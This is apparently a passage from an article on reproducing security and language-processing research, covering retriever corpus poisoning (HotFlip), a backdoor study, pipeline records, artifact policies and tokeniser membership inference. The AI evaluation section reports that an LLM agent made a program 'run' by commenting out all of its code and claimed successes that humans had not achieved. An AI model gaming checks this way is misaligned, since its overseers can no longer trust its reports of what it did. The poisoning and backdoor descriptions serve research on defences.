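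The published scores appeared in graphs, so the team had to read them off with a measuring program. As in the original results, both defences cut the classifier's accuracy sharply, and imitation worked better than obfuscation. Losing the lists does not seem to have affected these findings.

The larger problem was that the original study had no control group. Brennan and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on the disguised essays with its accuracy on the earlier writing. One person's earlier samples often cover similar subjects, which makes them easier to classify. The disguised essays were on a set topic, so accuracy would have fallen even if nobody had disguised their writing. Repeating the experiment on the same data could not measure how much of the drop came from the change in topic.

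Wang and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with new writers. Everyone wrote about their neighbourhood, and the team randomly assigned each person to obfuscation, imitation or no disguise. With ten candidates, a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The classifier identified the writer of 36.6% of the undisguised essays, 14.0% of the obfuscated ones and 21.5% of the imitations.

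Obfuscation therefore lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. If the classifier had scored 85% on the earlier writing (an invented figure), the original method would have produced an estimate of 71 points, including 48.4 points unrelated to obfuscation.

Obfuscation worked better than imitation this time, the reverse of the original result. In 2012 each defence had its own essay topic, so nobody could separate the effect of the defence from that of the topic. The reversal could also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 against the control group, but their tests appear to compare 1,000 randomly chosen sets of candidates, which reuse the same 17 to 27 people in each group. Only 21 different sets of 20 candidates can be drawn from the 21 control writers. The evidence that disguise works is stronger than these small groups alone could provide, because the results from the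 original 45 writers also support it.

Brennan and colleagues' 2012 study also tried translating texts into other languages and back by machine, but this part could not be reproduced because the translated texts and the details of the method are lost. The new team instead tried the idea on its control essays with a modern translation system. Translating the essays into Japanese and back lowered accuracy to 23.6%, which shows that the defence can work but not whether the 2012 figures were right.

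### Corpus poisoning with the original code

Released code removes many of these guesses but may still not explain a result. One example is an attack on dense retrievers, search systems that turn each query and passage into a vector and return the best-matching passages. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues showed that a few planted passages could appear in the results for many queries. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*.

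HotFlip starts with a random 50-token passage and improves it for up to 5,000 steps. At each step, it picks a token at random and shortlists 100 replacements using the retriever's gradients, which estimate how a change would affect the match. It keeps the best replacement if that makes the passage match a group of training queries more closely. The attack succeeds on a test query if a planted passage appears in the top 20 results.

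The table gives success rates on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia. The reproduced figures are averages over five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Retriever | One passage, published | One passage, reproduced | Ten passages, published | Ten passages, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% (2.7) | 98.1% | 97.2% (0.5) |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% (1.3) | 52.5% | 84.0% (1.6) |
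| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 0.0% (0.0) | 3.8% | 1.3% (0.3) |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 0.0% (0.0) | 10.6% | 7.0% (0.7) |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% (0.2) | 14.7% | 14.3% (0.5) |

Most results reproduced at least roughly. Contriever's published 84.2% is 1.5 standard deviations from the new average, a gap that seeds can explain. Seeds can't explain the gap for Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever trained further on the MS MARCO collection of web passages, whose published and new scores are about 37 standard deviations apart. The gaps for the two DPR retrievers with ten passages are small in percentage points but also look larger than seeds alone would produce.

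When seeds can't explain a gap, the next step is to look for a pattern in the other results. Li and colleagues tested Contriever-ms with one, ten and 50 passages on both Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and all six scores were higher than the published ones. Most scores for the other retrievers were equal to the published ones or lower. A wrong corpus or scoring script should have affected every retriever, so the cause is probably specific to Contriever-ms.

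Li and colleagues suspect a typo. A mistake affecting the whole row could explain the six discrepancies, but one mistyped number could not. The original team may also have stopped the search earlier for this retriever. Li and colleagues found that more steps generally made the attack on Contriever-ms stronger, especially with a single passage. That fits the gaps on Natural Questions, which shrink from 47.9 points with one passage to 15.1 with 50, but not those on MS MARCO, which grow from 7.4 to 60.4.

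The two teams could also have used different model weights under the same name. Anyone with access to older versions of the model could test this by checking how well each retrieves passages from an unpoisoned corpus. Li and colleagues emailed the original team but had received no reply when they published, so the cause is unknown.

The reported scores can also help identify a missing detail. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries for MS MARCO, enough to produce almost any percentage. But their five results with 50 planted passages are 97.7%, 95.3%, 4.7%, 25.6% and 11.6%, which match 42, 41, 2, 11 and 5 out of 43. Five matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the evaluation probably used only 43 queries. Each query would then account for 2.3 percentage points. For DPR-nq, the drop from a published 13.9% to 4.7% would come from about four queries if the original team used the same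 set. The increase for Contriever-ms, from 34.9% to 95.3%, is still far too large to dismiss.

Computing time limited what the team could check. The original code needed about four hours on one graphics processor for each planted passage, so 50 passages took roughly 200 hours, and the team ran those tests with one seed. The team also wrote a version that took 15 minutes per passage, but in the test with one passage against Contriever, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 2.7 to 19.9 points. Results from a faster substitute can vary too much between seeds to be judged against a tight tolerance.

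### Measuring how close two scores are

Instead of a pass or fail, Belz and colleagues propose a number for how much repeated scores vary. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives the formula in full:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* is their mean, and *s*\* is their standard deviation with a correction for small samples. For two scores, the correction divides the usual sample standard deviation by 0.798. The formula then reduces to 99.7 times the gap between the scores divided by their mean, so CV* is almost exactly the gap as a percentage of the mean.

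In an example published by Belz and colleagues, two groups of people rated the fluency of the same program's writing at 5.36 and 6.14 on a scale starting at 1. CV* is calculated on a scale that starts at 0, so the ratings become 4.36 and 5.14. The gap is 0.78 and the mean is 4.75, so CV* is 16.37, which matches the published value.

Contriever's scores of 84.2 and 80.1 differ by 4.1 and average 82.15, which gives a CV* of 5.0. Contriever-ms's scores of 0.5 and 48.4 give a CV* of 195. The maximum for two scores is about 199, which occurs when one of them is zero.

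Because of that limit, CV* can mislead when success rates are very low. With one passage on MS MARCO, DPR-nq had a published rate of 0.1% and a reproduced rate of 0.0%. The CV* is 199, so a difference of a tenth of a point looks worse than one of 48 points. CV* also depends on whether you count successes or failures. Contriever's failure rates of 15.8% and 19.9% give a CV* of 22.9, while its success rates give 5.0. The raw scores should therefore always appear beside the CV*.

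Belz suggests that CV* values below about 1 indicate good reproducibility for automatic measures, but only when both teams score identical outputs under the same conditions. HotFlip generates new passages in each run, so a CV* of 5.0 is not a failure by that standard. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods for advising people how to change an automated decision, also uses CV* instead of a pass mark.

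Belz measures how well findings reproduce by the share of pairs of systems that keep the same order. The five retrievers make ten pairs. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, nine pairs have the same order in the original and the reproduction, and with ten or 50 passages all ten do. The published ranking of the retrievers therefore reproduced well, although one of the scores behind it did not.

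### Exact reproduction or independent replication?

Drummond (2009) argued against exact repetition in the workshop paper *Replicability is not Reproducibility*. He calls it replicability, while most researchers now call it reproduction, and Barba traced this swap of terms to his paper. Drummond considers exact repetition the weakest way to test a result, because scientists ultimately accept an idea rather than an experiment, and a second experiment is more convincing the more it differs from the first.

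Drummond gives the speed of light as an example. In 1676 Rømer announced that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on the Earth's position, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, and repeating Rømer's observations would not have ruled these out. Most accepted his conclusion only after 1729, when Bradley found evidence for it in the apparent positions of stars. Drummond thinks that rerunning someone's code would mainly catch fraud, which he considers too rare to justify the work of preparing and sharing everything needed.

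The authorship experiment supports part of his argument. The reproduction agreed with the original but had the same main flaw. Measuring the effect properly required a new experiment with a control group.

Others put more weight on access to the original materials. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* cites Fokkens and colleagues, who in 2013 identified missing code and data as the main obstacle to reproducing language-processing research. The code includes preprocessing scripts, and a replicator without them may be testing something different from the original. In Discover's *Is Reproducibility Really Central to Science?*, an early advocate of reproducible research thought Drummond made some good points but was not fully convinced.

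Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 whose data they could get, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

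Data problems had the clearest link to failure. In five studies, the dataset described in the paper differed from the version online, and in four the paper did not explain how the authors split the data into training and test sets. The team could not reproduce any of these studies. It found that poorly documented code hardly mattered as long as the authors shared it, but the comparison with data problems is limited because the team could find most of these code problems only in papers with shared code, and it reproduced nearly all of those.

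Drummond's argument works best when the second experiment agrees with the first. When it disagrees, any difference between the two could explain why. If Li and colleagues had written their own version of HotFlip and got 48.4%, most readers would have blamed the new code. Running the original code ruled that out and exposed what may be an honest reporting error, so reproduction can catch more than fraud. When the code is available, rerunning it also usually takes less work than a new experiment, which is a good reason to do it first. But Gundersen and colleagues agree with Drummond that rerunning the code is not enough, since it repeats any mistakes the code contains.

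### How to word the verdict

Four verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The result is within the tolerance in every plausible pipeline tested | Disguising one's style by hand makes authorship harder to identify |
| Confirmed under some pipelines | The result is within the tolerance in some pipelines but not others | Mady and colleagues' detector, trained on normalised text, resists lookalike letters only if the test text is normalised too |
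| Not confirmed | The result is outside the tolerance in every pipeline tested | A single planted passage almost never succeeds against Contriever-ms on Natural Questions |
| Not testable | Something essential is missing and no reasonable substitute would test the same claim | The 2012 figures for translating a text and back |

A verdict should apply to each claim rather than to a whole paper. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides findings into small claims and judges each one separately. For one paper on a rare breast cancer, it lists 103 claims as reproduced, two as close and 23 as not reproduced, so labeling the whole paper either "reproduced" or "not reproduced" would be misleading.

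If the verdict is "confirmed", the report should list the pipelines tested, for example: "Confirmed in all 18 combinations of three snapshots, two extractors and three tokenisers, with success rates from 76% to 85% against a published 82%." If it is "confirmed under some pipelines", the report should name the pipeline choice that changes the result, when the runs are enough to identify it.

A result marked "not confirmed" may still be true, because the original experiment may have used a setting that the team did not think to try. The report should therefore record whether the clean baseline matched and which explanations the team has ruled out. "Not testable" means that too little evidence survives to test the result. The report should name what is missing, since someone may still have the file.

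## What to record and publish

Most of this guesswork would be unnecessary if authors published a pipeline record, a machine-readable list of each stage's input, tool version, settings, output counts and checksums. A checksum is a hash for checking that a file has not changed.

Suppose Ana tests an attack on word embeddings with her Wikipedia corpus and trains on a tenth of the lines to save time. Her record might look like the one below. The tools and numbers are invented, and a real record would give every hash in full.

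| Field | Ana's entry | Error a reader could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | English Wikipedia, dump of 1 June, articles file; SHA-256 `3f9a…` | A different dump or a damaged download |
| Extraction | `wikistrip` 2.1 with `--keep-tables`; 160,000,000 lines out | A version or option that treats tables, footnotes or templates differently |
| Filtering | Delete lines with no final punctuation mark; 160,000,000 in, 110,000,000 out | A missing rule or a wrong threshold |
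| Deduplication | Exact, by line, first copy kept; 110,000,000 in, 104,500,000 out | Comparing articles instead of lines, or removing near copies too |
| Normalisation | NFKD, accents deleted, then lowercase | Capitals or accents left in the text |
| Tokenisation | `split.py`, SHA-256 `b07c…`; punctuation discarded | Different token boundaries |
| Sampling | 10% of lines, seed 17; 10,450,000 lines; list of line numbers, SHA-256 `51de…` | A different sample |
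| Attack text | `attack.txt`, 1,250 lines, already lowercase, added after sampling; SHA-256 `c8e2…` | Attack lines that are missing, filtered out or in the wrong form |
| Line order | Shuffled after the attack text went in, seed 18 | Attack lines left at the end of the file |
| Final file | 10,451,250 lines, 230 million tokens; SHA-256 `9a41…` | Any remaining difference |

Line counts for each stage help a reader find where a rerun went wrong. If Ben reruns the pipeline and his count matches the published one after extraction but not after filtering, he should check the filter first. A hash of the final file would show only that the output differed, but he still needs it because two files can have the same number of lines and different text. Authors should hash the uncompressed file, since some compression programs store the time of compression, which changes the hash even when the text is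 the same.

For a security result, the entry for the attack text matters most. Ana added her 1,250 lines after sampling, so all of them are in the final file. If she had added them before taking the 10% sample, only about 125 would have remained, so anyone who repeats her work in that order would test an attack a tenth of the size. The line counts show that she added them afterward, because 10,450,000 plus 1,250 is 10,451,250.

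Ana records a hash of the sampled line numbers because the same seed can give a different sample if the code or the starting order of the lines changes.

A detector needs two preprocessing records, one for its training text and one for the text it classifies. Mady and colleagues' detector scored 15 points lower when the test text was not normalised, and a single "preprocessing" entry would not have shown why. The second record should also give the model's input limit, which end of a long text the software cuts, and any prompt template.

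*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives a practical minimum for a new study: code with fixed package versions, the exact data split or a script that regenerates it, and a note of the environment and seeds. It also recommends keeping the code behind the paper's figures separate from any general-purpose library. The library can then keep changing for its users without altering the code that produced the published figures.

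The pipeline script should write the record itself. An author who types it up months later can easily copy a setting from the wrong run, which may be how Schuster and colleagues' paper came to be inconsistent about the minimum word count. The script can also print a one-line summary for the paper, much as SacreBLEU does for translation scores:

`enwiki-0601 | wikistrip 2.1 +tables | final-punct | exact-line | NFKD -accents lower | split.py b07c | 10% s17 | +1250 after sampling | shuffle s18`

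### Where existing formats fit

Two existing formats cover part of this. One is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It is a list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and maintenance. Authors answer in prose, which suits questions of consent and licensing. But "we removed low-quality pages" would be an acceptable answer about cleaning, and nobody could rebuild the filter from it.

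Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2024, is a format that describes a dataset's files and fields so that software can load them. It can include checksums, so Ana could use it to identify her dump and her final file. She would still need the pipeline record for the steps in between.

### Checks that fit in a paper

Authors who cannot share their data can still publish a few numbers that let others check a rebuilt corpus.

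| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents and tokens | A missing filter, a much larger or smaller dump | Changes that leave the totals alone, such as lowercasing |
| Vocabulary size, with the minimum word count | Differences in case, accents and punctuation | Two differences that cancel out |
| Counts of the attacked words | Differences that affect the attack directly | Changes elsewhere in the corpus |
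| A short sample input with the output of every stage | The treatment of links, tables, accents and punctuation | The wrong snapshot or a quality filter's threshold |

Vocabulary size is often more informative than total word count. Van der Togt and colleagues' rebuilt New York Times corpus nearly matched the original in word count, but its vocabulary was a third smaller.

Counts of the attacked words take one line to report and can reveal a specific mistake. In the earlier example, "turkey" appears 1,000 times and "Turkey" 4,000 times. If a paper reports 5,000 for "turkey" and zero for "Turkey", the authors must have lowercased the text. Counting the word with a comma attached would also show whether the tokeniser separates punctuation.

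For the sample, Ana could use the passage about the café and print the result of each stage. The final tokens, `who · staff · re · opened · the · cafe`, show that she lowercased the text, removed the accent and split at the hyphen. They don't show that her extractor kept the table row and her filter then removed it. A reader who saw only these tokens might choose an extractor that drops tables, and would then lose any row that ends in a full stop.

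A good sample also includes a footnote, a number, a curly apostrophe, a Cyrillic "а", a zero-width space and a repeated line. Authors should write the unusual characters as code point numbers, such as U+200B for the zero-width space, because copying text from a PDF can change or lose them.

### How each kind of release decays

| Release | What it preserves | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Processed corpus | The exact text that the model read | Slowly, if an archive holds it; a legal complaint may force its removal |
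| Identifiers and a script | The choice of documents and the method | Pages change or disappear, and new package versions alter the output |
| Hashes only | A way to verify a copy that somebody already has | The hashes last but become useless once every copy is gone |
| Container | The software and its settings | The finished image lasts longer than the instructions for building it |

The processed corpus is best for reproduction, but nobody can use it to test a different extractor or filter, so Ana should also release her script. Wikipedia's licence allows people to share copies if they credit the source and keep the same terms, so studies based on Wikipedia rarely have a legal reason to withhold the processed file.

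A list of identifiers is much smaller than the data itself, but it depends on other people's servers. Only a third of the images in Conceptual Captions were still identical to the originals after five years. Even Wikipedia dumps have this problem, because the main download site keeps only recent ones.

A Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image, can stop working because it usually downloads parts from the internet. Chen found test cases that no longer built because the Dockerfile relied on an old version of Linux whose packages had moved to an archive server. He fixed three of them by changing one to three lines. SecArtifacts' *Submission instructions* recommend formats such as Docker images for software with many dependencies and ask authors to supply the Dockerfile as well. Both are useful because the image still runs when the Dockerfile fails, and the Dockerfile shows what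 is in the image.

Hashes of individual documents need some care, because anyone who has a document can check whether its hash is in the list. An attacker can also recover short texts by guessing. For example, there are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for matches. Publishing a single hash for the whole corpus avoids this.

### What the conferences now require

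USENIX had the strictest rules for 2026. Authors had to make their artifacts available when they submitted a paper, or explain in the paper why they could not. After conditional acceptance, the evaluation committee checked that all the promised artifacts were permanently available and matched what the authors had first submitted. Papers that failed this check without a good reason lost their acceptance. GitHub and personal websites did not count as permanent, so most authors needed an archive such as Zenodo.

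Checking whether the artifact works and reproduces the results remained optional. The call for artifacts includes no specific request for extraction settings or filter thresholds, but authors had an extra page to list their artifacts. Listing a pipeline record there would have given the committee a reason to look for it.

NDSS made artifact submission optional in 2026. For submitted artifacts, SecArtifacts' *Call for Artifacts* required a thorough README and encouraged a minimal working example, which evaluators run before the full experiments. A sample input with its expected output would work well as this example.

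The 2026 sample paper from ACM CCS has appendices headed "Open Science" and "Ethical Considerations". It follows the USENIX Security policy on ethics, and the ethics appendix does not count toward the page limit.

Such rules have made artifacts better and easier to find, but Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* that the rules have not yet led to more reuse.

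### Fixing a defence before testing it

A record made after an experiment cannot show whether the authors adjusted their defence once they had seen the results. Khan and P therefore hashed their sanitiser's source code, including its list of suspicious phrases and its table of lookalike letters, before they had any results on the attacks they had held back. The final code has the same hash, so they did not change the code after recording it. This makes it easier to believe their finding that the sanitiser worked much less well on new kinds of attack.

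They also wrote down 15 predictions before the relevant runs and later added one more, which they marked as late. Of the 16, five held, five held in part and six failed. For example, they had expected instructions hidden in the descriptions of the answer options to be the stronger attack, but these hardly worked. Publishing six failures does not prove that nobody edited the list, but it suggests that nobody edited it to look good.

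The main weakness is that readers have to trust the dates. Only a file's time stamp, which anyone can change, shows when the predictions were written, and no outside record shows when the hash was made. Posting the hash to a public archive before the tests would have fixed this without revealing the code. Khan and P also knew the held-back attacks when they wrote the sanitiser, and a hash cannot rule out that this influenced them.

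The published hashes include only the first 16 characters, which is enough to catch an accidental change. However, a dishonest author could prepare two versions of a program whose hashes begin with the same 16 characters. This would take roughly five billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can do. Matching all 64 characters is not feasible, so authors should print the full hash.

A hash of the source code doesn't cover the libraries that the code uses. If a sanitiser calls a Unicode library, a newer version of the library may treat some characters differently while the sanitiser's hash stays the same. The package versions therefore belong in the record too.

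### Can language models check artifacts?

Evaluating artifacts takes a lot of volunteers' time. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, built a toolkit to do some of the work and compared its verdicts with Olszewski and colleagues' manual ones. The first stage reads the paper and README and estimates how reproducible the work is. In the second stage, a language-model agent tries to install and run the code in a container. The table shows the combined results of both stages as numbers of papers, calculated from the published percentages.

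| Toolkit's verdict | Code ran for the human team | Code did not run for the human team |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9 | 11 |
| Does not run | 24 | 82 |

The toolkit agreed with the human team on 91 of 126 papers, or 72.2%, which is slightly worse than the 73.8% that a program would have scored by always answering "does not run". The toolkit also rejected 24 of the 33 artifacts that worked. The paper's text gives these wrong rejections as about 7% of all papers, but its table implies 19%.

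By Heye and colleagues' figures, the first stage rejected only six of 130 papers, and the code for three of those six had run. They stress that it let through almost 95% of the working artifacts, but it also let through nearly all the rest.

The agent was more useful. In a larger test on 311 artifacts, it set up 23 of the 82 (28%) that the human team had run. It also reported success on 46 that the team had not got running. Some of these may be real successes, since the agent could keep trying after a person had given up, but others may not be. In one trial during development, the agent got a program to "run" by commenting out all of its code.

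A third stage looks for the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues described. Its F1 scores were at least 0.92 on seven of them, but the data covered only 30 papers, ten of which were used to set it up. With so few test papers, one or two mistakes would change a score noticeably.

The toolkit used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini, so current models would probably install more of the code. That would not solve the problem Chen found, where code runs but tests the wrong thing. It might be safer to have a language model compare a pipeline record with the script and list any settings that differ, because a person could check each difference in a minute.

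### Copyright and personal data

Some authors have good reasons not to publish their corpus. Recent novels are under copyright, and real emails contain personal information. USENIX accepts licensing restrictions and ethical concerns as reasons for withholding data, if the reviewers agree, but still expects authors to share everything else.

For copyrighted books, the best partial release is usually a list of editions, the processing script, a hash of the finished corpus and the summary checks. Anyone who can get the same books can then rebuild the corpus and see whether it matches the hash.

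If authors release identifiers for public social media posts and a script to retrieve them, later copies of the corpus will lack any posts that their writers have since deleted. This protects the writers but makes the original result harder to reproduce, so it is especially important to report the original counts.

Private emails are better shared through restricted access, where an archive keeps the files and the authors approve each request. The authors can publish the code, the pipeline record and an invented email with its expected output. They should avoid publishing a full list of word counts, because even one occurrence of a rare surname could reveal that a particular person is in the data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that a team that can't release its data may still be able to release its code and preregister its analysis.

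### Working attacks

An attack that works in a paper may also work on a real system, but other researchers can often check the claim with a harmless version. Souly and colleagues' backdoor made models write gibberish, which demonstrates the method without giving anyone a harmful attack to use. Similarly, a team studying Wikipedia could publish the text it inserted into a local copy without releasing a tool for editing the live site.

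If the harmful part is essential, the authors can restrict access to it and publish the rest. USENIX's evaluators can also examine exploits that are still secret. They must keep the material confidential and may not retain it afterwards. The artifact can still earn badges for working and for reproducing the results.

The pipeline record rarely helps an attacker much. An exception would be the exact threshold of a company's live spam filter, since a spammer could write messages that score just below it. The authors could instead publish the threshold for a separate research copy of the filter and report results for that copy.

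### Insecure code

Released code can also put the people who run it at risk. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) ran automated scanners on 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. The scanners flagged 132,431 possible problems. The researchers judged 44.8% of those they reviewed to be relevant to security. An earlier version of the study, cited in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, covered 509 artifacts and gave a similar figure of 41.6%.

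These are shares of warnings, so they do not mean that nearly half of the artifacts are dangerous. One careless project can produce hundreds of warnings, and many problems matter only if somebody reuses the code elsewhere. For example, one program inserts an address typed by the user into a system command. This is safe enough when researchers type the address themselves, but if a company put the program on a website, a visitor could run commands on the company's server.

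The most widespread warning, in 611 artifacts, was about loading data from untrusted files. Some Python data formats can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Authors who release a corpus or a tokeniser can avoid this by using plain text or JSON, which only store data.

Pinning package versions makes a result easier to reproduce, but it also preserves any security holes in those versions. The scanners found packages with known vulnerabilities in 605 artifacts. Updating them could change the tokeniser's output, so authors should keep the original versions available in a container without internet access, with a warning not to use them elsewhere. Authors should also remove passwords and access keys before release. Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix or contain, so they are not a good reason to withhold the code.

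### Tokenisers that reveal their training data

A tokeniser can reveal information about its training text, even though it contains only a list of word fragments. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens for strings that are frequent in that text, and an unusual string may be frequent only because one website repeats it. For example, OpenAI's tokenisers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

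Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could use such tokens to identify the websites in the training data. They took about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4 and trained tokenisers on a random half of the sites. To test one site, their best attack trains 96 more tokenisers, some with the site and some without it. It ignores tokens that appear in both groups and checks whether the target tokeniser's remaining tokens look more like the first group's or the second's.

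The AUC rose from 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.771 for one of 200,000, probably because larger vocabularies can include rarer strings. For sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, it reached 0.882. A word classifier with no access to the tokeniser scored 0.513, so differences in date or subject are unlikely to explain the result. The attack also takes little compute, since training all 96 tokenisers took a little over two hours.

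In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) improved the attack by measuring how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens. With at most 20 extra tokenisers, they got AUCs between 0.750 and 0.875 on the same benchmark. The gain is less clear at a low false-alarm rate of 1%. With the largest vocabulary, the new attack found 36.8% of member sites and the old one found 34.6%, but the new attack did worse with the smallest vocabulary, finding 23.5% compared with 26.8%.

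Before running their own attack, Jain and colleagues checked their pipeline by repeating one of Tong and colleagues' results, and got an AUC of 0.515 where the original was 0.507. Checking first was a good idea, but this was a weak test because the attack they chose barely works and would probably have scored about 0.5 even if their pipeline had been quite different. Repeating the 0.771 result would have been a stronger test, although it would have taken longer.

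An obvious defence is to delete rare tokens. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that appeared fewer than 64 times in the training text, the AUC for the largest vocabulary fell from 0.771 to 0.717. The remaining tokens encoded only about 0.5% fewer bytes per token on Wikipedia text and 1.1% fewer on code. But Jain and colleagues adjusted their attack to the defence and still got an AUC of 0.768. They had to remove about 115,000 tokens, more than half of the vocabulary, to bring it down to about 0.59.

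With the smallest vocabulary, Jain and colleagues' attack scored about 0.82 against the defended tokeniser and 0.750 against the undefended one. Deleting tokens is unlikely to have made the tokeniser reveal more. The researchers retuned the attack for the defended tokenisers but used a fixed formula for the others, so the 0.750 may understate what an attacker could do.

All of these scores are for whole websites. Tong and colleagues also tested a single document containing unique tokens, but an ordinary page may have none, which would make it harder to identify. A positive result concerns the tokeniser's training data, which may differ from the model's. For instance, GPT-3 used a tokeniser trained on an older collection that was only one part of the model's training data.

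The simplest solution for most researchers is to use a public tokeniser instead of training one on private text, and to give its name, version and hash in the pipeline record. If the private text needs its own vocabulary, as medical notes might, they can restrict access to the tokeniser and publish its hash, its vocabulary size and a few invented sentences split into tokens.
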